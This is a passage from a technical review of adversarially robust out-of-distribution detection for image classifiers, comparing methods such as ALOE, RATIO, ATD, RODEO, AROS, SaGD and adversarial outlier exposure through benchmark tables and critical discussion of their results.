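| Perturbed familiar images, ordinary outliers | 93.4% | 0.978 | 0.784 | 88.9% |
| ALOE (both perturbed) | 93.9% | 0.983 | 0.913 | 54.0% |

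Perturbing only the familiar images raised outlier exposure's AUROC under attack from 0.251 to 0.784, and perturbing the outliers as well, as ALOE does, raised it to 0.913. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that perturbed only the outliers, so their results don't establish whether both changes are necessary. ALOE's FPR95 is less favourable than its AUROC. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the attacked familiar images, it still accepted more than half of the attacked OOD images.

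Results varied greatly between datasets. ALOE's FPR95 under attack was 0.7% for traffic signs but 92.0% for CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% for traffic signs, and from 75.3% to 71.6% for CIFAR-100. These figures come from single training runs and a short attack, and later tests with stronger attacks revised them.

Augustin and colleagues combined ACET with perturbed familiar images in RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution). Its ℓ2 budget is 1 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for familiar images. The 0.25 budget is close to ALOE's, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.22.

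RATIO searches for perturbed familiar images by maximising the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, then updates the model using the ordinary classification loss. Augustin and colleagues found that, in a search of only seven steps, maximising this gap produced a higher classification loss than maximising that loss directly.

This table shows their CIFAR-10 results. "Accuracy, attacked" is the classifier's accuracy under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For attacked AUROC, they altered only the OOD images, with a budget of 1, so these figures aren't comparable with those for ALOE.

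| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Perturbed familiar images only (0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

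Perturbing the outliers mattered much more than perturbing the familiar images for detection under attack. RATIO's attacked AUROC was only slightly higher than ACET's, even though ACET used a smaller network. These figures are averages over six OOD sets, two of which are noise. On CIFAR-100 alone, RATIO's attacked AUROC was 0.730.

Perturbing familiar images had clearer benefits elsewhere, raising accuracy under attack from 52.3% to at least 70.5%. It also seemed to stabilise training: Augustin and colleagues had no trouble training RATIO on CIFAR-100, where ACET had failed. But RATIO's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 was only 0.545, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%.

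Each kind of perturbation also made the other more effective. Adding perturbed outliers to perturbed familiar images raised accuracy under attack from 65.0% to 70.5%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outliers act as extra training data, because both terms of the objective train the model to keep its prediction constant when the image changes slightly.

Meinke and colleagues chose not to perturb familiar images, mainly because doing so lowers accuracy. They also argue that a perturbed familiar image may no longer be familiar. The detector should accept an image if the change resembles camera noise, but it may be right to flag one if the change is highly atypical. Perturbing familiar images makes sense if someone might try to get genuine inputs misclassified or rejected. If the only concern is that the detector will accept unfamiliar inputs, these results give little reason to perturb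 familiar ones, apart from more stable training.

### Which target to give the outliers

CEDA, ACET, ALOE and RATIO all train the model to predict a uniform distribution over the classes on outliers. This requires no change to the network, and the model's ordinary confidence serves as the detector's score.

RATIO's drawback is that it also lowers confidence on familiar images. Augustin and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With the smaller perturbation budget for familiar images, RATIO's error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 20.0%, because the model was much less confident than its accuracy justified. When they mixed in an equal number of outliers with random labels, the error fell to 6.6%. RATIO is thus better calibrated when half of the inputs are unfamiliar, as in its training batches. Dividing the logits by a temperature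 of 0.43, which sharpens the predictions, reduced the error on familiar images to 2.7%.

The main alternative is the extra output for "unknown", which ATOM uses. A model with this output can stay certain that a picture shows a truck rather than a cat, even while it gives some probability to "unknown". Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two targets with the same network and training schedule. They took their outliers from OpenImages, because the creators of the older web collection had withdrawn it over offensive images. These are FPR95 figures for CIFAR-10, without any attack:

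| Target and score | Accuracy | Average of seven sets | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, confidence | 95.2% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Uniform, confidence | 95.1% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Extra output, probability of "unknown" | 95.2% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra output, largest known-class probability | 95.2% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% |

The probability of "unknown" was the best score for detecting house numbers and the worst for detecting CIFAR-100 pictures, where it did worse than a model trained without outliers. This score can fail when an OOD picture looks more like the familiar data than like the training outliers. The largest known-class probability also depends on whether the picture clearly belongs to one class. The order changed when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, with an average FPR95 of 31.1% for the probability of "unknown", 33.3% for the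 largest known-class probability and 35.0% for the uniform target.

Across five combinations of familiar data and outliers, the three averages differed by at most 0.3 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the extra output with the largest known-class probability as the safest option when little is known about future inputs. They didn't train on perturbed outliers, so whether the targets are also equally good in min-max training remains open.

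Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a third target in *AOE*. They argue that a uniform target discards useful information, since a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat. Their target is the model's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature T.

Suppose a model with the classes cat, dog and truck gives an image of a school bus the logits 0, 0 and 3, so it predicts "truck" with probability 0.91. With T = 2, the target for "truck" is 0.69, which requires a smaller correction than the uniform target of 0.33. The model learns T during training. One term of the loss makes the softened prediction more uniform, and another moves the model's prediction closer to the softened one.

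The new target affects how fast training proceeds more than where it ends up. The target is computed from the prediction, so it softens as the prediction does. For any fixed T above 1, the two match only when all the logits are equal, which is again the uniform prediction. If the predictions still reflect the resemblance between school buses and trucks, it is because the classification loss counteracts the outlier loss or because training stops before the predictions become uniform.

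Using a ResNet-18, Wan and colleagues measured modest improvements over outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 19.8% to 17.4% for OOD sets that resemble the familiar data and from 13.1% to 10.6% for the others. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 30.7% to 30.1% for the similar sets and from 54.8% to 46.1% for the others. Accuracy was 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than with outlier exposure but below the plain model's 95.1% and 77.3%. The extra-output method had the lowest accuracy of these methods, at 93.8% and 76.0%.

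Preserved resemblance doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a control experiment, Wan and colleagues gave outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. On CIFAR-100, these labels achieved about half of the larger improvement, reducing FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%. On CIFAR-10, they made the corresponding FPR95 slightly worse. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps less when the outliers are unrelated to every known class, because the softened labels are then nearly uniform anyway.

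Softened labels could preserve most of the false confidence that an attack adds to a perturbed outlier. Suppose a search has raised a ten-class model's confidence that a mailbox is a truck to 0.9999. The softened target at T = 2 is still 0.97 for "truck". With that target held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to the top logit is only 0.03, compared with 0.90 for a uniform target. Softened labels did improve DAL, a method that trains on the worst outliers within a set distance of the originals. They lowered its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 35.3% to 32.2% for similar OOD sets and from 47.3% to 41.6% for the others. But Wan and colleagues tested only ordinary OOD images, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

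### Setting the weight and the budget

Bitterwolf et al. and Augustin et al. both interpret the weight λ as the expected ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. If a picture is r times as likely under the outlier collection as under the familiar data, an ideally trained model assigns it a probability of 1/(1 + λr) of being familiar.

If the score is this probability, as with the extra output, λ changes the scores but not their order, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. If the training target for outliers is uniform and the score is the model's confidence, λ can change the order. For example, consider a ten-class model and two pictures. The first is somewhat outlier-like (r = 2), but if it were familiar, it would belong to one class with probability 0.99. The second looks familiar (r = 0.1) but is blurred, and its largest class probability is 0.60.

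| Confidence | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier-like but clear | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Familiar but blurred | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Raising λ, the weight on the outlier loss, makes the detector rely less on how clearly an image fits a class and more on how the familiar data differ from the outliers. ACET uses λ = 1, which assumes that half of all inputs are unfamiliar, but few applications will see that many. Lowering λ makes confidence on familiar images more realistic, but if it is too low, the model will remain confident on perturbed outliers.

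Wan and colleagues also tried changing the weight during training, without an inner search. On CIFAR-100, fixed weights of 0.5 and 1 performed about as well as weights that rose gradually from near zero to one, although a rise along a cosine curve did best overall. A gradual rise might help more with perturbed outliers, because it reduces the early advantage of predicting a uniform distribution for every picture.

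The budget ε should cover the changes an attacker could make without turning the outlier into a familiar image, so it can be larger for random noise than for photographs. Augustin and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images to raise their robust models' confidence in a chosen class. Visible features of that class, such as pointed ears for a cat, began to appear at an ℓ2 distance of 1. They question whether a model should be robust to larger changes, because the image may have started to show something else.

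The familiar images need a separate budget, and a larger one isn't always better. When Augustin and colleagues doubled RATIO's familiar budget from 0.25 to 0.5, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.1%, accuracy under attack rose by less than three points, and attacked AUROC stayed about the same.

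## Training when no suitable outlier collection exists

Min-max training lowers a model's confidence around its training outliers but has little direct effect on regions that contain none. This is a particular problem for data such as brain scans or handwritten digits, which hardly resemble anything in a collection of web photographs.

A poor choice of outliers can also hurt a detector for ordinary photographs. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) retrained ALOE and a newer method, ATD, using house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise as outliers instead of the usual photographs. Both became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

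### Distance and direction

Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the position of the outliers matters. In the model, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. OOD inputs and training outliers have the same spread but different centres. The best robust classifier places a flat boundary halfway between the familiar data and the training outliers.

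Suppose the OOD inputs are centred 4 units away, the outliers lie in the same direction, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5.

| Distance of outliers | Distance of boundary | Familiar inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69% |

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for small attacks, the total error grows as the outliers move farther beyond the OOD inputs. Their theorem doesn't cover outliers closer in than the OOD inputs, as in the first row, where the detector rejects too many familiar inputs.

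The theorem explains less than it seems to, because distance changes only where the boundary lies. All four classifiers rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, and setting their thresholds on familiar data would make them identical. In a real network, distance may also matter because very distant outliers, like ACET's noise images, do little to help the model reject photographs that resemble the familiar ones.

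The direction of the outliers from the familiar data affects how the classifier ranks inputs. If all the outliers lie on one side of the familiar data and the OOD inputs lie on the other, the classifier scores the OOD inputs as more familiar than the familiar data, and no threshold can separate the two correctly. Outliers spread evenly around the familiar data produce a closed, spherical boundary, which catches OOD inputs from any direction. A good set of outliers therefore needs to surround the familiar data, which few existing collections do.

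### ATD: generating outlier features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) in 2022. It adds artificial outliers to training using a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an example is familiar. The generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator accepts as familiar, so these examples should move towards the parts of the boundary that are currently weak.

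ATD's generator produces feature vectors instead of images, because these have far fewer numbers and are easier to imitate. The features of real images come from a classifier that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already trained to resist attacks, with its last layer removed. Training the discriminator then involves four steps:

1. Attack a batch of familiar images to lower D, and compute the features of the altered images.
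2. Attack a batch of real outliers to raise D, and compute their features too.
3. Generate a batch of artificial features and leave them unchanged.
4. Update the discriminator to accept the first group and reject the other two.

The generator's own updates push D up on its artificial features. The full objective is

(average of log min D(f(x′))) + α · (average of log(1 − max D(f(u′)))) + (1 − α) · (average of log(1 − D(G(r)))),

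where f computes features, x′ and u′ are altered versions of a familiar image and an outlier, and G(r) is the generator's output for random numbers r. The discriminator maximises this quantity, the generator minimises it, and α is 0.5.

ATD still needs real outliers. It uses photographs of food to stabilise training and house numbers from SVHN to choose the best version of the discriminator.

### Why attacking the generated samples did not help

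Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that attacking the generated samples as well is unnecessary, since the generator's training already makes them hard to reject. They also tested the idea on points in a plane, with a fixed group of familiar points, a fixed group of outliers to one side, and randomly scattered "generated" points that they redrew every epoch.

Attacking the familiar points during training widened the margin around them, though less on the side facing the outliers. Attacking the outliers tightened the boundary on that side, which made OOD inputs slightly harder to disguise but familiar points easier to push out. Attacking the generated points didn't make OOD inputs harder to disguise. Azizmalayeri and colleagues think this is mainly because the generated points keep changing, so the discriminator never has a stable set of perturbed points to learn from. However, the scattered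 points didn't come from a trained generator, so this example can't be used to test the claim that a generator's samples are already adversarial.

The CIFAR-10 ablation gives more direct evidence. The attack altered both familiar and OOD images, with a budget of 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Version | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATD | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | 0.706 | 0.029 |
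| No attacks while training the discriminator | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| Generator makes images, not features | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| Same, with the generated images attacked | 0.916 | 0.546 |

Attacking the generated images lowered AUROC by only 0.014. The robust features mattered much more, and the method collapsed without them. With them, AUROC under attack was 0.511 even when the discriminator had never seen an altered image.

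The average of 0.693 also combines very different results across OOD sets. Under the same attack, AUROC was 0.937 for flowers and 0.902 for handwritten digits, but only 0.470 for Tiny ImageNet. It was 0.380 for CIFAR-100, which the average leaves out. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data instead, average AUROC was 0.877 without an attack and 0.553 with one, not far above chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that altering both groups of images effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and that altering one group is more realistic. When they altered only the OOD images, ATD's AUROC was 0.862 on CIFAR-10 and 0.739 on CIFAR-100.

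### RODEO: turning familiar images into outliers

RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, starts from the familiar images themselves and changes each one just enough to make it something else. It relies on the caption-matching model CLIP and on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. For a dataset of screws, the procedure is:

1. Find words close in meaning to "screw", such as "nail", and discard any that are too similar to it.
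2. Add descriptions of damaged versions, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
3. Take a familiar image and add noise equivalent to between 30% and 60% of the full diffusion process.
4. Remove the noise gradually, and use CLIP's gradient at each step to steer the picture towards one of the new descriptions.
5. Discard the result if CLIP still matches it too closely to "screw".

The amount of noise in step 3 is random. More noise allows larger changes to the original image, so the outliers end up at various distances from the familiar data. The different descriptions should move the outliers in different directions.

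RODEO then trains a classifier with an extra output for outliers, using ten-step PGD to perturb both the familiar images and the generated ones. ATD's argument against attacking generated samples doesn't apply, because RODEO generates its images before training and uses the same set throughout.

To test the outliers separately from the rest of the method, Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same detector on outliers from several sources. In each test, one class of a dataset was familiar and the others were OOD. They attacked both groups with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten random starts, using a budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. These are the AUROC figures under attack:

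| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans | Covid-19 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.234 |
| Dream-OOD (generated) | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| RODEO | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.583 |

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's generated images were barely better than ImageNet photographs, which don't have to be generated. The large gains were on digits and medical scans, which look nothing like those photographs. Dream-OOD also generates outliers, but Mirzaei and colleagues found that its outliers often differ in style from the familiar images because its image generator learned mostly from web pictures.

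RODEO failed on photographs of manufactured products with and without defects, although its "broken" descriptions should suit such data well. Its AUROC was 0.615 without an attack and 0.149 with one.

Mirzaei and colleagues also gave each source of outliers a single score that combined closeness and variety. This score doesn't fully predict robustness. For CIFAR-10, blends of ImageNet photographs and familiar images scored slightly higher than the plain photographs (3.34 versus 3.21), but AUROC under attack was 0.308 with the blends, compared with 0.693 with the photographs. This may be because a blend still shows part of a familiar object, so the model has to learn to reject content it must accept elsewhere.

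In the more usual test, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes familiar, RODEO's attacked AUROC averaged 0.695 over nine OOD sets, and ATD's averaged 0.649 over the same sets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, RODEO averaged 0.647 and ATD 0.490. Mirzaei and colleagues report higher averages for ATD because they leave out the other CIFAR dataset, which is among the hardest tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.378 for RODEO and 0.371 for ATD.

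### AROS: sampling features and making them stable

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, a method that creates outliers without using any extra images. AROS trains part of the network to undo small changes to the features, rather than attacking the outliers.

AROS first trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images and removes its last layer, much as ATD does. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws random points from these distributions, and keeps those with a probability density below 0.001 as artificial outliers. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, these points would lie at least 3.5 units from the mean.

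The threshold is harder to interpret when there are many features, because density depends on their number and scale. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of eight dimensions, even the centre of a class has a density below 0.001, so all the points would pass, including typical ones. Mirzaei and Mathis report that changing the threshold made little difference to the results.

The features next go through a neural ordinary differential equation. An ordinary network layer changes its input in one jump, but here the features z move continuously for a fixed time, with a velocity h(z) that the network learns:

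dz/dt = h(z).

A point where the velocity is zero is an equilibrium. It is stable if nearby points stay nearby, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. For example, if dz/dt = −2(z − 1), the equilibrium is at z = 1. An attack that moves z to 1.3 creates an error of 0.3, which shrinks to 0.3 · e⁻², or about 0.04, after one unit of time. If the velocity were +2(z − 1), z = 1 would still be an equilibrium, but an unstable one, and the same error would grow to about 2.2.

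With many features, a matrix A replaces the number −2 and describes how each feature's velocity changes when any feature changes. Small errors decay if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. This is guaranteed if every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A matrix with the rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.6 and −1.4.

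AROS's training loss has four terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss for telling familiar features from artificial outliers. The second penalises velocity at the training features to encourage each one to be an equilibrium. The last two encourage the matrix at each of those points to meet the diagonal condition. A final layer with perpendicular weight vectors keeps the equilibria of the two groups apart. The detector's score is the probability this layer gives to the outlier class.

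These theorems don't guarantee that AROS resists a given attack. The loss encourages the theorems' conditions but doesn't ensure that they hold, and stability applies only in some neighbourhood of each equilibrium. That neighbourhood may be small enough for an attack on the pixels to push the features outside it.

Even so, the measured improvement was large. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, AUROC under attack was 0.801 for AROS and 0.378 for RODEO, the best earlier method in the comparison. The attack altered both familiar and OOD images, using 1,000 steps of PGD with ten random starts and a budget of 8/255. With the datasets swapped, the AUROCs were 0.670 and 0.290. FPR95 on the first task fell from 81.3% to 45.2%, so AROS still accepted almost half of the attacked CIFAR-100 images.

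Mirzaei and Mathis also changed one component at a time. These are AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 under the same attack:

| Version | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Classification loss only | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| First stage trained without attacks | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 |
| Random noise as artificial outliers | 0.853 | 0.765 |
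| Food photographs added as outliers | 0.904 | 0.816 |

The stability terms made by far the largest difference, and the choice of outliers mattered much less. Adding real photographs raised AUROC under attack by only 0.015, about the same as the standard deviation between training runs. In RODEO's results, by contrast, poor outliers ruined the detector. The exact location of the outliers may matter less once the features are stable.

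The third row shows a surprising result: with features from a classifier trained without attacks, AROS still reached an AUROC of 0.567, while ATD fell to 0.029. The stable dynamics may correct most of the damage. They may also keep PGD from finding damaging perturbations, because shrinking small differences also shrinks the gradients PGD needs. Two stronger attacks, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack, lowered the full method's AUROC only to 0.789 and 0.764, which makes a complete failure of the PGD test less likely. An attack designed for these dynamics would be a better check.

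### Training without any outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025) use no real or artificial outliers in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, SaGD, learns features in which each familiar class forms a compact cluster and scores an input by its distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the training images.

The network represents each image in two curved spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where training pulls images towards the centre of their class and pushes the centres apart. The other is a hyperbolic space, which suits categories that divide into subcategories. During training, an attack called Jitter alters the familiar images so that the classifier mislabels them. Jitter adds random noise to its objective and favours smaller changes once the label has flipped.

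Training on attacked images tends to produce a "sharp" loss, meaning that a small change to the network's weights raises it steeply. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. For example, if two solutions have the losses 50w² and 0.5w², both zero at w = 0, moving w by 0.1 raises the first to 0.5 and the second to only 0.005, so sharpness-aware minimisation favours the second. Methods that perturb outliers also train against a worst case, but they search for it by changing an outlier's pixels instead of the network's weights.

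On CIFAR-10, SaGD averaged an FPR95 of 27.7% and an AUROC of 0.948 over six OOD sets, each tested without an attack and under five attacks. ATD averaged 42.6% and 0.874 in the same tests. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 49.9% for SaGD and 67.6% for ATD.

Despite the method's name, sharpness-aware training contributed only a small part of the improvement. Without it, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 27.7% to 32.4%, while AUROC barely changed. Without the Jitter attack, FPR95 rose to 73.4%. Replacing Jitter with PGD was even worse, and reduced AUROC from 0.958 to 0.603 even on unaltered images. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting to one type of attack, but the drop on unaltered images suggests that the training itself is fragile.

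It is also unclear whether the test attacks on SaGD targeted the detector's score or only the classifier's label. On CIFAR-100, PGD lowered SaGD's FPR95 from 50.9% to 48.3%, so the detector worked slightly better under attack. An attack that directly targeted the detector's score should not improve detection. SaGD's results therefore can't be ranked against those of AROS or RODEO.

### Data, cost and scores

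ATD and RODEO still search for perturbed outliers, while AROS and SaGD use stable features and a smoother loss instead. All four attack familiar images at some stage, so they all require the extra computation of adversarial training.

| | ATD | RODEO | AROS | SaGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in training | Food photographs and generated features | Altered familiar images | Sampled features | None |
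| Also needs | OOD images to select the model | Class names, CLIP and a diffusion model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Attacked in training | Familiar images and real outliers | Familiar and generated images | Familiar images | Familiar images |
| Training | 5 hours, plus about 9 for the feature extractor | About 16 hours, plus image generation | 200 epochs with attacks, then 100 on features | 500 epochs with attacks |

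RODEO needs no outlier collection for each new task, but its CLIP model was trained on 67 million examples. Generating 10,000 small images or 1,000 larger ones takes about an hour. ATD's times were measured on a slower graphics card than RODEO's, so the two aren't directly comparable. AROS uses a very large network, and by the earlier estimate, its ten search steps make each first-stage training step take nearly eight times as long as an ordinary one. SaGD uses a much smaller network but computes a second gradient for every update.

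Mirzaei and Mathis report results for ATD, RODEO and AROS under the same 1,000-step attack as before. The familiar data here is CIFAR-10, and each cell gives AUROC without the attack, then with it.

| OOD images | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.820 / 0.371 | 0.756 / 0.378 | 0.882 / 0.801 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.879 / 0.390 | 0.830 / 0.382 | 0.930 / 0.864 |
| Places | 0.925 / 0.598 | 0.962 / 0.702 | 0.908 / 0.835 |
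| LSUN (scenes) | 0.960 / 0.681 | 0.990 / 0.851 | 0.906 / 0.824 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.948 / 0.659 | 0.977 / 0.787 | 0.889 / 0.812 |

Without an attack, all three methods average about 0.90 over these five sets. Under attack, the average falls to 0.54 for ATD, 0.62 for RODEO and 0.83 for AROS. AROS is also much more consistent, although RODEO does slightly better on LSUN. The methods also use different networks, so the table compares complete systems rather than ways of making outliers.

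## Whether the training helps on ordinary unfamiliar inputs

Training on perturbed outliers prepares a detector for attacks, but most of the unfamiliar inputs it receives will be ordinary. The evidence that the training helps with these is weak so far. ACET's search barely improved detection on real photographs, and most of ATOM's improvement on ordinary images came from choosing harder outliers, not from perturbing them. DivOE gained a few points, but only when it left some of the outliers unchanged. The reported gains for a method from 2025 are much larger.

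### Adversarial outlier exposure

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, perturb every training outlier with one FGSM step that lowers its energy:

x̂ = x − ε · sign ∇E(x).

The step makes an energy-based detector rate the outlier as more familiar. Training then applies the ordinary outlier-exposure penalty, with a weight λ of 0.5, to the altered outlier x̂ instead of the original x. By the earlier estimate, searching for x̂ makes each training step only about a third longer.

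The perturbation targets the energy, but the penalty depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. Training can still raise the energy. The penalty's derivatives with respect to the logits, pₖ − 1/K, add up to zero, so a small step on the logits themselves brings them closer together without changing their average. An outlier with the logits 6, 2 and 1 would move towards 3, 3 and 3, where its energy would be −4.10 instead of −6.02. The update actually changes the network's weights, so the average can drift, but the main effect is still the desired rise in energy.

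Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for ten epochs, and most of the improvement came in the first three. They generated roughly 10,000 outliers with BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the familiar dataset, so the method needs no separate outlier dataset. They fed BigGAN random numbers with a variance of 2, which makes its images less realistic.

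The results are averages over eight OOD test sets: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, textures, the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, and cropped and resized versions of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes.

### How much of the gain comes from random noise

As a control, Botschen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with Gaussian noise. These are the averages for the energy score, without any attack on the test images:

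| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.869 | 43.7% | 0.818 | 47.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.938 | 28.9% | 0.844 | 42.4% |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 0.966 | 16.3% | 0.911 | 31.2% |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | 0.968 | 16.0% | 0.937 | 24.7% |

Random noise supplies most of the gain over ordinary outlier exposure. It accounts for 0.028 of the 0.030 improvement in AUROC on CIFAR-10, and 0.067 of 0.093 on CIFAR-100. The gradient lowers FPR95 by a further 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it adds 0.002 to AUROC, which could easily be chance. The paper's error bars show the spread across the eight test sets, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

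The noise and FGSM perturbations may not have been the same size. As written, the paper's formula makes ε the variance of the noise, so ε = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.71, while the FGSM step changes every value by exactly 0.5. But FGSM also did better than noise across a range of ε values, so the difference in size probably doesn't explain its advantage.

The gains are smaller when confidence is the score. AUROC on CIFAR-100 rises from 0.817 with ordinary outlier exposure to 0.845 with noise and 0.861 with the gradient step. On CIFAR-10 the three figures are 0.944, 0.947 and 0.951.

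These results are hard to reconcile with those for DivOE, where perturbing every outlier made detection worse than perturbing none. One difference is that DivOE perturbed outliers from an existing collection, while the BigGAN images seem to have been poor outliers to begin with. On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure with the BigGAN images reached an AUROC of only 0.844, while ViM, a score that combines features with logits and needs no outliers, reached 0.901. Perturbation may therefore help weak outliers more than good ones. Botschen and colleagues suggest a test with real outliers.

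### The size of the step, and why PGD did worse

The paper doesn't give the pixel scale for ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of that size can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. The step is probably smaller. The software library used in the experiments, pytorch-ood, prepares images for the pretrained network by subtracting an average colour and dividing by about 63/255 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.model.wrn*). If the perturbation comes after that, ε = 0.5 is about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 31/255, which is still about four times ATOM's limit of 8/255.

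A step of 0.1 in the paper's units was enough to make the outliers' energies resemble those of familiar images. Detection kept improving with larger steps, then levelled off and declined slightly. Accuracy was a little lower than with ordinary outlier exposure. At ε = 0.5, it was 94.4% rather than 94.5% on CIFAR-10, and 74.8% rather than 75.5% on CIFAR-100.

Botschen and colleagues also tried PGD and found that FGSM consistently gave better results, but they give no figures or explanation. The result is surprising because PGD normally lowers the energy further within the same budget. PGD should have worked better if outliers were most useful when they looked as familiar as possible.

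PGD may make the outliers too hard. If every outlier is perturbed, the model never trains on an easy one, and it has to reject images that it scores as more familiar than the real familiar data. This explanation would fit the DivOE results, which came from five steps of PGD.

Alternatively, the grain may matter more than the energy. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, which covers the image in a strong fine-grained pattern. PGD can reverse direction between steps and leave many values only partly changed. Random noise is also grainy, and it produced most of the gain without using the energy. Comparing FGSM and PGD outliers at equal energy, and again at equal average pixel change, would help separate the two explanations.

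### What the test sets leave out

If grain is what helps, the choice of test sets matters, because two of the eight contain only noise. Results on noise can vary widely between networks. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure. The Wide ResNet accepted none of the Gaussian noise images, while the DenseNet accepted 99.5% of them. On handwritten digits and three sets of photographs, the two networks differed by less than 9 percentage points.

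Two of the eight test sets are noise, and they could account for much of the average gain. If AUROC on those two had risen from 0.63 to 1.00 and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.093, which is the whole gain on CIFAR-100. The breakdown by test set suggests this isn't what happened. All the training methods did worst on the sets most like the familiar data, but adversarial outlier exposure did better there than the others. The noise sets probably raise every method's average more than they exaggerate the differences between methods.

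The resized images are a bigger problem. Botschen and colleagues treat resized Tiny ImageNet and resized LSUN as the sets closest to CIFAR-100. But shrinking a large photograph to 32 by 32 pixels can leave jagged edges and other artefacts that CIFAR images lack. A model trained to reject grainy outliers might flag these images because of the artefacts rather than because the object is unfamiliar. In that case the improvement wouldn't carry over to a mailbox photographed by the same camera as the stop signs. A test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, on which ACET made no progress, would have been more informative, but it isn't among the eight.

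### The cost of perturbing familiar images

Several studies report that adversarial training worsens detection of ordinary unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly concern training on attacked familiar images, not attacked outliers. Song and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on familiar images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 8/255, then applied existing detectors to it. The table shows the FPR95 of three of these detectors on OOD images from ImageNet.

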